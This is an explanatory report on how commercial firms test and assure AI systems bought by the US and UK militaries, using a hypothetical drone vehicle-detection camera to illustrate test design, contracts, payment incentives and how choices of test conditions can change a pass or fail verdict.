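# Commercial AI Assurance Firms in Defense Procurement and the Incentive to Certify

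## What AI assurance means when a military buys AI

AI assurance means gathering and judging evidence that an artificial intelligence system does what its maker claims, safely and lawfully, in the use its buyer intends. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a 2024 briefing from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), describes the aim as "justified confidence" that a system meets its requirements. Armed forces often need that confidence in products they did not make. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) notes that an industry supplier can be a government's only option for the most advanced systems.

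The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Commercial firms now do some of the assurance work alongside government testers, and who pays them varies by contract.

### A drone camera and its contract

Suppose an army wants a camera system for its surveillance drones, with software that spots vehicles on the ground and marks them on an operator's screen. The contract allows the software to miss at most 1 vehicle in 100 by day, in clear weather or light haze, over open country and small towns. This purchase is hypothetical, but Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017, does a similar task, detecting and identifying objects in imagery and video.

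Engineers call the share of real vehicles that the software finds its recall, or probability of detection:

recall = vehicles found ÷ (vehicles found + vehicles missed)

The contract therefore demands a recall of at least 0.99. It sets no limit on false alarms, which lower the software's precision, the share of its marks that fall on real vehicles. In a test with 10,000 objects, of which 100 are vehicles, software could meet the contract by finding 99 of the vehicles while also marking 900 sheds, rocks and haystacks. Only 99 of its 999 marks would be right, a precision of about 0.10. Accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, would mislead the army even more. Software that marked nothing would be right about 9,900 of the 10,000 objects and score 99%, while the software that finds the vehicles would score 91%.

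The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the same problem with a chemical attack detector. A contractor rewarded only for detection will penalize missed attacks heavily in training, which raises false alarms, possibly until soldiers cannot use the device. The guidebook advises testers to find out which measure the developers are trying to maximize and what the contractor earns for it. Even a well-chosen measure may not be enough, since technical scores may not track performance in operations, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. The army also has to decide what counts as a miss. A truck that crosses the picture for ten seconds appears in some 300 frames of ordinary video, and the software may detect it in some frames but not in others.

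### Test reports, opinions and decisions

The light, weather and terrain in the contract are the camera's operating domain, the stated conditions in which a system has to work. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive for British military AI, calls this the "operational design domain". It requires teams to demonstrate that a system performs across the whole domain, including at its boundaries and in realistic edge cases, and behaves safely when inputs fall outside it.

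Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs are degraded, unfamiliar or deliberately manipulated. For the camera, such inputs could come from dust on the lens, a model of truck absent from the training pictures, or a tarpaulin that an enemy has painted to fool the software. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that specialists use the word in two senses. Some mean that small changes in the input do not change the output, while others mean that the system's worst performance is still acceptable. The camera could be robust in the first sense but not the second if its answers stayed the same as the picture grew slightly noisier, but it missed every vehicle under camouflage netting.

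Militaries use the term "test and evaluation" for running tests and judging the results. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system. Testing produces data about a system's behavior under stated conditions, and evaluators judge that data against stated criteria. An authority, typically outside the test organization, then decides whether to field the system, weighing the evaluators' judgment alongside operational need, cost and schedule.

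Purchase documents follow the same divisions. A test report on the camera might record that the software missed 8 of 1,000 vehicles in one set of recordings. An assessor, a firm or body that tests or judges an AI system made by someone else, might add its opinion that the camera meets its requirement over open country but that the evidence from towns is limited. An official who has read both can still accept the camera for use in towns because the units need it now. That would be a legitimate decision about risk, but it would add no evidence about how well the camera works in towns.

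Certification is a formal statement by an authorized body that a system or company meets a standard. A program usually needs several certifications from different authorities, covering areas such as safety, cybersecurity and airworthiness. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, makes the program manager responsible for obtaining them. A commercial firm can test a system thoroughly and write a favorable report without the authority to certify it.

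### The assurance case

An assurance case sets out the reasons to believe a system is fit for use. Richard and colleagues describe it as claims about what must hold, evidence that bears on the claims, and an argument that connects them. The main claim about the camera is that it misses no more than 1 vehicle in 100 in its operating domain. The evidence is the record of which vehicles it was shown in recordings and which it missed. The argument must justify expecting those results to hold on a drone in the field.

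Readers most easily overlook the argument, which connects the evidence to the claims. Testers collect evidence from a particular version of the software, under particular conditions, at a limited number of sampled points and with a chosen measure, and each of these has to match actual use. If the testers filmed in July and the army flies in November, the miss rate may be correct but of little use to the army. Richard and colleagues warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument create an appearance of assurance. They study agentic AI, software that pursues goals through chains of actions. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, they concluded that such systems weaken the argument while leaving claims and evidence intact. A camera is a simpler product, but the argument in its assurance case can also fail.

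Powell and Oswald recommend that supplier and customer build the case together, because the supplier controls development and knows commercially sensitive facts about the system. They also found that government bodies often understand the technology less well than the companies do, and that suppliers need stronger incentives to be open about it. Such a buyer depends heavily on what the supplier chooses to disclose, unless the contract requires more disclosure or someone else examines the system.

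### From requirement to fielding

The purchase begins when the units that fly the drones ask for help finding vehicles. A program office, the military team that buys a system and is responsible for its cost and schedule, turns the request into a requirement. The office could require a camera that performs as well as a human observer. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts a similar argument, that an AI system poses no greater risk than the person or technology it replaces. The American guidebook advises caution about comparative requirements, since the parties can dispute whether the standard is the best human or the average one, on a good day or a typical day. A fixed limit of 1 miss in 100 avoids that dispute.

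The program office wants a camera that works, on time and within budget. Current American policy strongly emphasizes speed. In its November 2025 *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, the Department of War tells the whole buying system to accept more risk and to favor equipment that meets needs sooner, even when it does not meet every requirement. A companion memo directs officials to tie managers' incentive pay to the delivery of capability, according to GovWin IQ's trade summary, *Defense Acquisition Transformation Efforts Target Supporting Systems and Processes*. A program manager under such rules has reason to fear a late test failure, but is also responsible for equipment that does not work.

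The vendor is the company selling the AI system, here the detection software. It wants the military to accept the system, pay for it and order more, and it usually wants to keep its training data and methods secret. It decides which pictures to train on, how to design the model and when to declare it ready. A prime contractor often stands between the vendor and the program office. The prime holds the main contract, chooses suppliers and makes the parts work together, and it wants the complete drone to pass on schedule. Its engineering choices can alter the vendor's product. For example, if the drone's computer is small, engineers may have to compress the model, and the Department of Defense manual tells testers to consider how compression affects performance. Under the November 2025 strategy, the military would deal directly with more suppliers instead of going only through the big primes.

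The contract also determines how much an outsider can learn. Unless the program office negotiates access to training data, development history and diagnostic readings, the vendor can withhold them as intellectual property, and testing then takes longer. The Department of Defense guidebook suggests that a buyer might invite bids with different levels of disclosure and weigh the price of more disclosure against the savings in testing.

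The assessor then tests the system. The American manual provides for an independent test dataset that shares no items with the development data and that testers never show to the developers. A vendor that knows the test pictures can tune its software to them, and the camera's score would then overstate its ability on new ones. Within its budget and contract, the assessor decides which tests to run, how to interpret the results and how bluntly to report them. It wants to be right because its reputation depends on that, but a commercial assessor also wants its fee and the next assignment, and both may come from someone whom a harsh verdict would hurt.

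The approving official decides whether to accept the camera, restrict its use (to open country, for example), send it back or refuse it. In the United States this official is increasingly a portfolio acquisition executive, who runs a group of related programs. *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) quotes Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, describing each such executive as "the single accountable official". According to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), the Air Force delegated decision authority for most of its programs to these executives from July 4, 2026. The official wants useful equipment in the field soon and does not want to answer for a failure there. Because the same person is responsible for delivering the portfolio, they decide whether to accept the camera while under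 pressure to meet the schedule.

### Why learned systems are harder to accept

In conventional software, an assessor can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and back. Engineers split the requirement into statements of what the software must do, then into detailed statements of how, then into code. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that machine learning often breaks this chain at the detailed level. Nobody writes the rule an aerial camera uses to recognize a van half hidden by a hedge, because the training process derives it from labeled pictures. Nobody has a complete specification of how vehicles look from above, either. The assessor therefore has to infer the camera's general behavior from samples.

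Testing a sample of conditions reveals more about an aircraft than about a learned model. Engineers can describe an aircraft's limits as ranges of altitude, speed and weather. Inside those limits its performance mostly changes smoothly, and engineers know where it doesn't, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense guidebook explains that for most learned models, no theory predicts where performance will change suddenly, and failures can occur anywhere in the range of conditions. Standard test designs assume that behavior between two tested points resembles behavior at those points, so they tend to make a learned system look more predictable than it is. A low average miss rate can also hide a complete failure in one situation. If white vans on pale gravel make up 1 in 200 of the test vehicles, the camera can miss every one of them and still use only half of its allowed misses.

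The camera's behavior depends on its data as much as on its code. The same program trained on different pictures is in effect a different product, and the Department of Defense manual notes that even repeated training on the same inputs may yield different models. If the training pictures show too few vehicles in shadow, for example, the camera will be worse at finding them. Test data can have similar gaps. Footage that mirrors ordinary traffic may contain hardly any of the rare military vehicles the army cares about most.

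Vendors also retrain their models often, and a verdict applies only to the version the assessor tested. If a vendor adds snow scenes to the training data before winter, the camera may improve over snow but get worse over dry fields, because training on new examples can erase older abilities, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. British rules require tests of both old and new behavior after an update. Retesting everything after every update would be slow and expensive, so somebody has to judge which updates need a fresh assessment, and the vendor usually knows most about what has changed.

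The camera is still one of the easier cases because it uses supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. The Department of Defense manual treats this as the most mature area for operational testing. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI, which produces text or images. The British directive accepts individual errors in some systems if the overall result is acceptable, but it forbids adopting AI where the difficulty of assuring a system leaves too much risk.

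An official who accepts the camera therefore relies on other people's judgment of a product whose failures are hard to find, and several of those people benefit if it passes quickly. How far the official can trust an outside assessment depends on three questions. Does payment bias the assessor's verdict, and does it matter whether the vendor or the military pays? What can tests show about a system like this one, even if the assessor is honest? Can procurement rules reward an assessor for finding failures?

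## The firms, their contracts and who pays them

According to public records, the American and British governments pay a wide range of firms to test military AI. They include Deloitte, a large consultancy; Advai, a British company that specializes in testing AI; and Scale AI, a San Francisco company that also sells data and software for building models. Many of the published sums are ceilings on what buyers may order under an agreement, and actual spending can be far lower.

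### American contracts

The broadest American arrangement began at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's AI hub. Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the center's request for bids set a ceiling of more than $249 million for AI testing services. In 2022 JAIC announced blanket purchase agreements with 79 firms, 44 of them small businesses and 35 large. These agreements fix terms in advance so that government offices can place orders as needs arise. Each has a limit of $15 million. Seventeen firms at that limit would use up the whole ceiling, so a place on the list did not guarantee much work.

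The CDAO later took over the center's work and now manages the agreements. Contracting officers at any federal agency can place orders without a fee, according to Tradewinds' *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)*, a page on the office's purchasing site. They can order existing test software, commission new tools or hire a firm to run the tests. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services*, a leaflet for buyers, offers "vetted vendors" for work from preparing datasets to operational testing, and estimates that an order takes less than 90 days. The leaflet also advertises government validation as a competitive edge for AI products, so a vendor can profit from a favorable result without having paid for the test.

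Under these rules, the customer could be a central testing body or the program office whose own system is being tested. The military pays in both cases, but the program office also has a delivery date to meet.

By November 2026 the CDAO had become the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts were urging the office to publish as much information as the CDAO once did.

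Scale AI's first Pentagon testing job was narrower. In 2024 the CDAO hired the company for one year to work out how to test large language models, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing and evaluating*. Testers can score a vehicle detector against pictures in which people have marked every vehicle, but written answers are harder to score because several can be broadly accurate and still differ in meaning. Scale planned to have Defense Department insiders help write pairs of questions and answers, and to have several layers of reviewers check that each answer was as good as one from a human in the military. Testers would use the pairs as an independent dataset to score existing models, and would write model cards, short documents on where each model works best. Officials wanted to automate much of this so they would have a rough idea of each new model's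 strengths when it arrived.

Scale's later agreement is much larger and covers far more than testing. It began in September 2025 with a ceiling of $100 million over five years, and the first project was a $40.7 million order for AI-ready data, according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon*. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $500 million. Writing for the company in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, Harris (2026) says that any part of the department can start a project for any Scale product or service without a new competition, and that the CDAO pays part of the cost. The deal is an other transaction agreement, a type of US contract for prototypes and follow-on production that is exempt from most standard procurement rules. Data work alone took up two-fifths of the original ceiling, so neither total shows how much the Pentagon spends on assurance.

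In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an evaluation harness and benchmarks, in a program called MYSTIC DEPOT. The harness is software that gives any vendor's AI the same tasks, then records and scores the results. The benchmarks are standard sets of tasks built around government work. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* reports that the harness must run on classified and disconnected networks, simulate failing communications and launch automated attacks on the AI, and that bidders for the benchmarks must explain how they would stop vendors from gaming the tests. The agencies also want tests of whether people and AI together do better than either alone, according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). Bids were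 due on March 24. The winning company would supply the equipment, while the government would define the criteria and use the harness across many programs.

### British contracts

Defense research contracts partly funded Advai's early growth. The UK's Defence and Security Accelerator, which funds new military technology, gave the company one contract worth £296,415 in September 2022 and another worth £314,434 in January 2023, according to the government register Contracts Finder (2022, 2023). Advai also tested AI models side by side for the Royal Navy and worked with the government's AI Safety Institute, according to DSEI Gateway News' *UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers* (2025).

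The navy work led to the AI Model Arena, a platform on which the Ministry of Defence compares competing AI products. The ministry's Defence AI Centre announced it in November 2025 with two partners, Advai and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, a state-backed investor. *The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025), written for Advai, describes the process. Advai and its customer first design tests for one military use, such as detecting objects. Vendors then submit trained models through a common software interface. Every model goes through the same tests under normal conditions, difficult conditions and deliberate attack, and the results appear on a leaderboard. Fawcett gives the supplier's own estimate that the Arena can evaluate up to 20 times as many models as a traditional pilot project, in half the time and for less money.

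The Arena went live in March 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' commentary *AI in defence*. In September it opened a competition for software that detects military objects for swarms of autonomous drones, a product similar to the drone camera. The Ministry of Defence's *UK4 Notice* sets out three stages. Suppliers had from September 16 to October 11 to show what their models could do. Those that advanced spent the second half of October working with military users and more representative data, and a third stage will follow in early 2027. Stotles' *UK4 Notice*, a copy on a commercial tender site, gives the value as £2.5 million, which is for the drone software, not Advai's testing.

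Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* presents the platform as a first filter, ahead of more comprehensive testing before deployment, so a high place on the leaderboard is not a certification. The announcement also predicts that the approach will eventually give the same insight as more intensive reviews, only faster. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the first is the safer guide. Hogan Lovells notes that testing before deployment cannot settle the questions that arise once users connect a tool to other systems and begin to rely on it.

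In December 2025 the ministry also bought outside technical help for the Defence AI Centre. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025) records 49 bids and a total of £17.5 million for five contracts:

- Capgemini won AI data and technology.
- Deloitte won AI assurance.
- Applied Data Science Partners won generative AI.
- Rowden Technologies won "battlespace advantage".
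- Advai won data science.

The notice calls this "client-side" support, meaning the firms help the buyer. It gives one total for all five firms, so Deloitte's share for assurance is unclear. It also lists price as the only award criterion, which would be a surprising way to choose an assurance adviser. That entry may be unreliable, because another part of the form contains what looks like a placeholder.

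QinetiQ, a British defense company, does physical testing of equipment at 16 Ministry of Defence sites under a long-term partnering agreement. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) credits the arrangement with Europe's first successful demonstration of a piloted aircraft teaming with an autonomous one. A May 2025 government announcement values the contract at £1.5 billion, but the contract covers many kinds of military equipment, not only AI.

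International bodies appear less often in these records. Karner and colleagues cite a NATO AI laboratory and one run by MITRE, an American nonprofit, as examples of public testing labs. Britain is also working on common standards with Australia and the United States, its partners in the AUKUS security pact. Deloitte has a £180,000 contract to advise on an "AI Passport", a set of standards for fitting AI into military equipment, according to Contracts Finder (2025).

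### Four ways to pay an assessor

In the contracts above, public money pays the firm that tests or advises, though not always directly. Karner and colleagues describe, for example, how British police gave the testing of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company, so the company's immediate customer was another tester.

A vendor could also choose and pay the assessor itself, which is called a vendor-paid assessment. The maker of the drone camera, for example, might pay a testing firm for a report and attach it to its bid. One official described to Karner and colleagues an ambition for a process that would allow this. The government would set criteria and thresholds, and contractors and outside firms would provide assurance to that standard. The government would then validate the AI system, using its own testers or a third party. An outside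 firm might therefore work for the vendor during assurance and for the government during validation.

A prime contractor has its own reasons to check the camera software before accepting it, so it too might pay a specialist to do it. The military would bear the cost indirectly, through the price of the drone. The report would go to the prime first, and the main contract would determine whether the program office had a right to see it.

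Vendors can also buy testing software and run it themselves. Advai uses a government purchasing catalog to offer automated tests that fit into a developer's process for building and releasing software. Because the catalog serves public bodies, the entry shows that such tools are on sale, but not which defense companies use them. Government teams that build their own AI can also test it themselves. Scale's generative AI platform lets them adapt, evaluate and deploy a model with one product. Interviewees in the British study distrusted self-assessment by vendors and compared it to marking one's own homework.

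Contract notices document payment by the military in detail but provide little information about the other three routes. Governments publish much of what they buy, and the notices for Advai's two research contracts are marked as published "for transparency purposes only". When a testing firm makes an agreement with a vendor or prime, often neither company has to announce it. The published record could therefore make payment by the military look more dominant than it is.

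### The firms' other business

Scale sells the Pentagon much more than evaluations. Under the $500 million agreement, a military office can buy labeled images to train a vision model, software to build and test that model, and Donovan, a generative AI tool that helps officers and analysts make decisions. Scale also helps governments put AI into use. *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, a November 2026 company article by Mohamed, presents a framework based on dozens of deployments. It notes that agencies can easily reverse their choice of model, because models change every few months. If so, an assessment of any one model would soon be out of date, and a firm that sells both assessments and deployment would have regular work from each.

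Scale's investors and partners include companies whose models it might have to judge. Meta, which develops language models, backs Scale, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). When Scale won the 2024 contract to develop tests for language models, DefenseScoop listed Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among Scale's partners.

Advai's business is closer to pure testing, though its catalog entry also offers help with developing and monitoring AI. The listed price is £30,000 per license per month, or £360,000 for a full year, which is more than either of its defense research contracts was worth. Advai also has customers outside defense, including the UK's financial regulator, which hired it in September 2025 for £280,560 to support live testing of AI. The notice on Find a Tender, another government register, records that the regulator had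 assessed conflicts of interest. Advai runs the Model Arena for the Defence AI Centre and provides the center with data science support. Deloitte supports the center on assurance while advising on the AI Passport standards.

These are facts about income and ownership, and they do not show that any of the firms has softened a verdict.

### What drives and limits demand in Britain

The most detailed public account of demand comes from Karner and colleagues, who work mainly at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. Between August and October 2025 they reviewed government guidance and held 15 interviews with people from government and industry. The study covers national security agencies and the police as well as the armed forces. The sample is small, and some interviewees sell assurance. The study also aims to help the market grow, so it is better evidence of the obstacles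 people encounter than of how large the market should be.

The intelligence agencies buy relatively little assurance from outside. They adopted AI early, when few assurance firms existed, and had the skills to build their own methods. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has released one of its tools, Bailo, for others to use. Bailo stores models with their documentation, and each model goes through a technical review and a policy review.

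The armed forces depend more on contractors. Interviewees saw "pockets of excellence" in the military's general testing work but described its AI assurance as "nascent" or still exploratory. Several said outside firms were critical because the Ministry of Defence lacks the staff and resources to do everything itself. Some also expected hiring contractors to be cheaper, at least in the short term, than building and maintaining test facilities. The ministry's directive on dependable AI has also increased demand by giving buyers and suppliers a common starting point, although interviewees wanted it to be more detailed.

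Buyers also want someone to check vendors' claims. Interviewees complained that no authoritative, independent organization could help them separate an AI product's real abilities from its marketing. They also wanted independent tests of government-built systems. An outside assessor therefore offers buyers both labor and independence. A buyer who needs independence has more reason to ask about an assessor's ties to vendors than one who mainly needs labor and may accept a capable firm despite those ties.

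Limited access to information accounts for much of what holds the market back. Assessors often cannot see the training data or learn how the military will use a system, which makes it hard to design relevant tests. Secrecy also narrows the choice of firms, because some buyers can work only with companies and staff that hold security clearances. In policing, one interviewee described returning to the same few vetted companies. Police organizations worried about becoming locked in to particular vendors of both AI and assurance.

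Buyers also struggle to tell a good assessor from a bad one. There is no established certification for AI assurance providers, and interviewees used the word "assurance" for anything from narrow technical tests to a review of a whole organization's processes. Some buyers adapt their own procedures instead of hiring anyone. A certification scheme would help only if the accrediting body knew enough about defense to judge the assessors, and interviewees doubted that such expertise would be easy to find. There is also a mismatch in skills, since many firms concentrate on the most advanced general-purpose models, while the armed forces need to assess a much wider range of systems, including the drone camera.

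Money and timing put small firms at a disadvantage. A startup may be unable to take on a risky project, give up the rights to a tool it develops or survive on short contracts that end with a pilot. Much of the UK's military funding for autonomous systems will not arrive until 2027. One official said a ministry that bought AI the way it buys tanks would get "one model a decade". Karner and colleagues propose multi-year partnerships with industry and trials of outside assessors on low-risk systems. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise recommends that Britain develop a trusted market of suppliers and assessors.

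Culture also limits demand for assurance. One interviewee said that colleagues saw it as "standing still and thinking about the problem" and valued it less than delivery. Others reported that some buyers assume any system the government has bought has already passed an assessment. By contrast, some officials trust outside assessors less than their own staff, and one objected to any process entirely "outside of Crown control".

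### Market forecasts

Forecasts for the industry are very large and poorly supported. Mind Foundry, a British AI company, repeats a forecast that the global AI assurance market will grow from $1.62 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, which would require revenue to more than double every year on average. Karner and colleagues cite the same figure for 2030, along with an estimate that AI assurance contributed £1.01 billion to the UK economy in 2024. At recent exchange rates that is about $1.3 billion, or around four-fifths of the estimated world market in 2023. The UK and global estimates must define the industry differently, so combining them would be a mistake.

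The British government projects £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption are removed. That implies growth of about 30% a year. All these figures cover the whole economy, including banks and hospitals, so they don't directly estimate what armed forces will spend.

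## How a robustness assessment is carried out

An assessor of the drone camera does roughly the same work whoever pays. The firm decides what to test, obtains the software and a set of pictures, chooses how to score the results, runs the tests, studies the failures and writes a report. Contracts leave much of this unspecified, and two careful assessors can make different choices.

### Agreeing on the claim and the operating domain

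The assessor starts with the contract, the vendor's description of the camera and the army's plans for using it. The contract describes the operating domain in terms such as "light haze" and "small towns", which are too vague to test. The assessor and its customer have to agree on the software version, the lens, the flying height, the smallest vehicle that counts and the point at which light haze becomes thick haze. They record these in a test plan, along with the conditions the tests will cover.

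Small decisions at this stage can change the verdict. If the plan defines light haze as visibility of at least 5 kilometers, the test excludes recordings made at 4 kilometers. A limit of 3 kilometers would include them, and the camera would probably miss more vehicles. Instruments can measure the visibility, but someone who knows where and when the army will fly has to choose the limit.

The plan also determines how much of the product to test. CDAO sorts tests into four levels: the AI model alone, the model inside the larger system, the system with its human operators, and the whole in realistic missions against realistic adversaries. An assessor hired to test only the model can measure how well the model marks vehicles in recordings, but not whether the marks reach the operator's screen in time or whether a tired operator notices them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,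 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable AI, calls it an "abstraction error" to treat a finding about one part as a conclusion about the whole.

### Testing through the interface or with access to the internals

An assessor can test the camera software as a customer would use it, by sending in pictures and receiving marks. Advai's *Research overview* calls this a black-box assessment. The assessor needs an API, a connection through which other software sends requests, but no knowledge of the model's design or training data. In a white-box assessment, the assessor also has access to the model's internals. Advai's chief executive describes using both methods in *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, a case study by DASA, the British defense accelerator that funded the company.

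Testing through the interface is enough to measure how often the software fails in any condition for which the assessor has pictures. It is also quick and protects the vendor's secrets. But the assessor cannot check whether its test pictures were used in training, and it has to look for weak points by trial and error. With the training data, the assessor could search for duplicates and count the hazy scenes in it. With the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, it could calculate which changes to a picture would affect the answer most, and so find weaknesses in far fewer attempts.

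Even with full access, an assessor has to run tests to find out how the camera will behave. Vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the Pentagon's guidebook on developmental testing, notes that these generally have no straightforward interpretation. Full access does help the assessor choose better tests and explain the results with more confidence.

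The buyer has to arrange this access before signing the contract. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing lists what testers should seek: the developer's computing environment, its datasets, the model's design and trained parameters, and its training methods, in enough detail to check the developer's results. Powell and Oswald recommend contract clauses that compel disclosure.

### Assembling the test pictures

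The Pentagon manual distinguishes four datasets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it with the second, which they draw from the same population. They share the third with testers so that both sides measure the finished model consistently. Testers keep the fourth, the independent test dataset, to themselves. It should contain familiar and unfamiliar examples, allow for erroneous inputs and grow over time. It may also include synthetic pictures. For the camera, the assessor might combine army footage with new recordings and have people label every vehicle.

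Labels contain errors. If a labeler overlooks a van that the model detects, the assessor will count a correct detection as a false alarm. A tool in CDAO's testing software uses a model's detections to flag labels that may be wrong, but a person still has to decide whether the label or the detection is correct. CDAO also warns testers about dividing data between training and testing, saying "you will almost certainly get it wrong the first time", and advises them to save some data for later.

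Deciding which conditions to include is harder. Four times of day, three levels of haze, two kinds of terrain, five types of vehicle and three flying heights already make 360 combinations. The share of these that the tests cover is one measure of test coverage. Few buyers could pay to film enough vehicles in every combination to support a reliable estimate for each, so the assessor has to accept little or no footage for some of them.

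The Department of Defense manual suggests two checks on the test data. Testers can measure how much the test data differ from the training data, since a test made of near copies of the training data would be too easy. They can also check whether the test includes the combinations of conditions that occur in operations. For example, a dataset could contain many examples of haze and many of towns, but none of a town in haze.

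### Choosing measures and pass marks

The assessor has to decide what counts as a miss. Suppose the software marks a truck in 290 of the 300 frames in which it appears. An assessor who counts frames records a miss rate of 3.3%, well over the limit. One who counts the truck as found if the software marks it at least once records no miss. Counting the truck once is reasonable if the operator needs only one alert, but counting frames is better if another system has to track the truck continuously.

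Detection software gives each possible vehicle a confidence score and marks only those above a threshold. With a lower threshold, it finds more vehicles but raises more false alarms. A vendor could meet this contract's requirements by setting the threshold very low, because the contract doesn't limit false alarms. The assessor should test the software at the threshold operators will use and include false alarms in the report, even though nobody asked for that information.

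Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors must be free to define their own measures and standards of success, instead of only checking those a company has picked. They also recommend preregistration, in which the auditor writes down the questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, which makes it harder to move a pass mark to suit a score. But CDAO tells testers from experience that their first measures will not be the right ones. An assessor can follow both pieces of advice by reporting the result on the original measure, then adding the result on a better one and explaining the change.

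### Running the tests

Fawcett uses "robustness" only for Advai's tests under difficult conditions and "security" for those under deliberate attack. Other specialists use "robustness" for both, so a buyer should check which tests a robustness score covers.

For ordinary inputs, the assessor runs the independent pictures through the software, compares its marks with the labels, and counts the vehicles found, vehicles missed and false alarms in each condition. The main risk is testing the wrong product, since a vendor might submit the full model while the drone carries a compressed one. An assessor with both can run the same pictures through each and look for vehicles they disagree about, because at least one model is wrong in each of those cases. This method is called differential testing.

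Degraded inputs take more preparation. The assessor can wait for haze and film in it, or use software to add haze to clear pictures. CDAO's collection includes a tool that uses sensor models to simulate realistic degradation. With simulation, the assessor can test the system on the same street at ten levels of haze and see at which level it starts to miss more objects. But simulation can mislead if, for example, it applies a uniform gray wash to the whole picture, because real haze hides distant objects more than near ones. Comparing some simulated scenes with real recordings reduces that risk, but the assessor still has to judge how severe the conditions should be.

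Testing manipulated inputs means deliberately trying to make the software fail, within agreed limits on what an enemy could know and do. The Department of Defense manual requires these tests to cover several kinds of attack, including corrupting a model's training data, deceiving the model in use and extracting information from it. An assessor who finds no weakness in three days using only the software's interface has learned much less than one who finds none in three months with access to its internals, so the report should state the assessor's time, access and skill.

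Pass marks are also harder to set for attacks. The camera's average result over 50 attempts to deceive it would be a poor guide for the army, because an enemy who discovers one that works will use it repeatedly. The assessor and the buyer have to decide together which attacks are plausible and whether a single successful attack should fail the camera.

### Analyzing the failures

The assessor then has to find out what the misses have in common. It might sort them by vehicle, background, light and distance, and notice that half involve pale vans on gravel. Some software can highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the model's answer. The highlighting may suggest, for example, that the model relies on shadows, but the assessor needs new pictures, with and without shadows, to confirm it.

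The choice of which failures to count can change whether a system passes. Suppose the camera misses 12 of 1,000 vehicles, or 1.2%, and fails. The assessor then finds that trees hid three of the missed vehicles so completely that no observer could have seen them, and removes them from the test. The camera has now missed 9 of 997, or 0.9%, and passes. Reviewing only the misses will almost always improve the score. The exclusion is defensible if the assessor also removes equally hidden vehicles that the camera found, and if the report gives both miss rates.

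Failures also help the vendor by showing what training data to collect next. But a second test on pictures the vendor has already seen would prove little. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest planting identifiable items in the test data, which can later reveal whether a model was trained on that data.

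### Writing the report

Under the same proposal, the auditor should report the scope and any exclusions, with the reason for each, such as a company's refusal to give access. The auditor should also give the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning and the recommended repairs. Another auditor with the full report and the same access should be able to repeat the main steps and reach similar conclusions. The company may correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor records any objections the company makes.

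The assessor has some freedom in wording the findings, and could report that the same camera "meets the requirement, with reduced performance in haze" or that it "fails in haze."

### How one camera can pass and fail

Suppose the camera misses 0.5% of vehicles in clear air and 5% in haze. Its overall miss rate depends on *h*, the share of test vehicles that appear in haze:

miss rate = (1 − *h*) × 0.5% + *h* × 5%

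If 5% of the vehicles are in haze, the miss rate is 0.475% + 0.25% = 0.725%, and the camera passes. If 30% are in haze, the miss rate is 0.35% + 1.5% = 1.85%, and the camera fails. The result changes from pass to fail when about 11% of the vehicles are in haze.

Both assessors could be honest. The first might have based the proportion of haze on a year of weather records, and the second on the autumn month in which the army plans to deploy. The contract permits either choice because it names the conditions without giving their proportions. A third assessor could read the contract as requiring no more than 1 miss in 100 in each condition. The camera would then fail whatever the mix, because it misses 5 in 100 in haze.

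An assessor who wanted a particular verdict could get it by choosing how much of the test takes place in haze, and readers could not detect this from a report that gave only the overall rate. Preregistration offers limited protection, because an assessor who already suspects that the camera is weak in haze can choose a convenient mix in advance. Reporting separate rates for hazy and clear conditions works better. The army can then weight the rates by its own weather forecast, and can also consider not using the camera in haze.

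### Language models and agents

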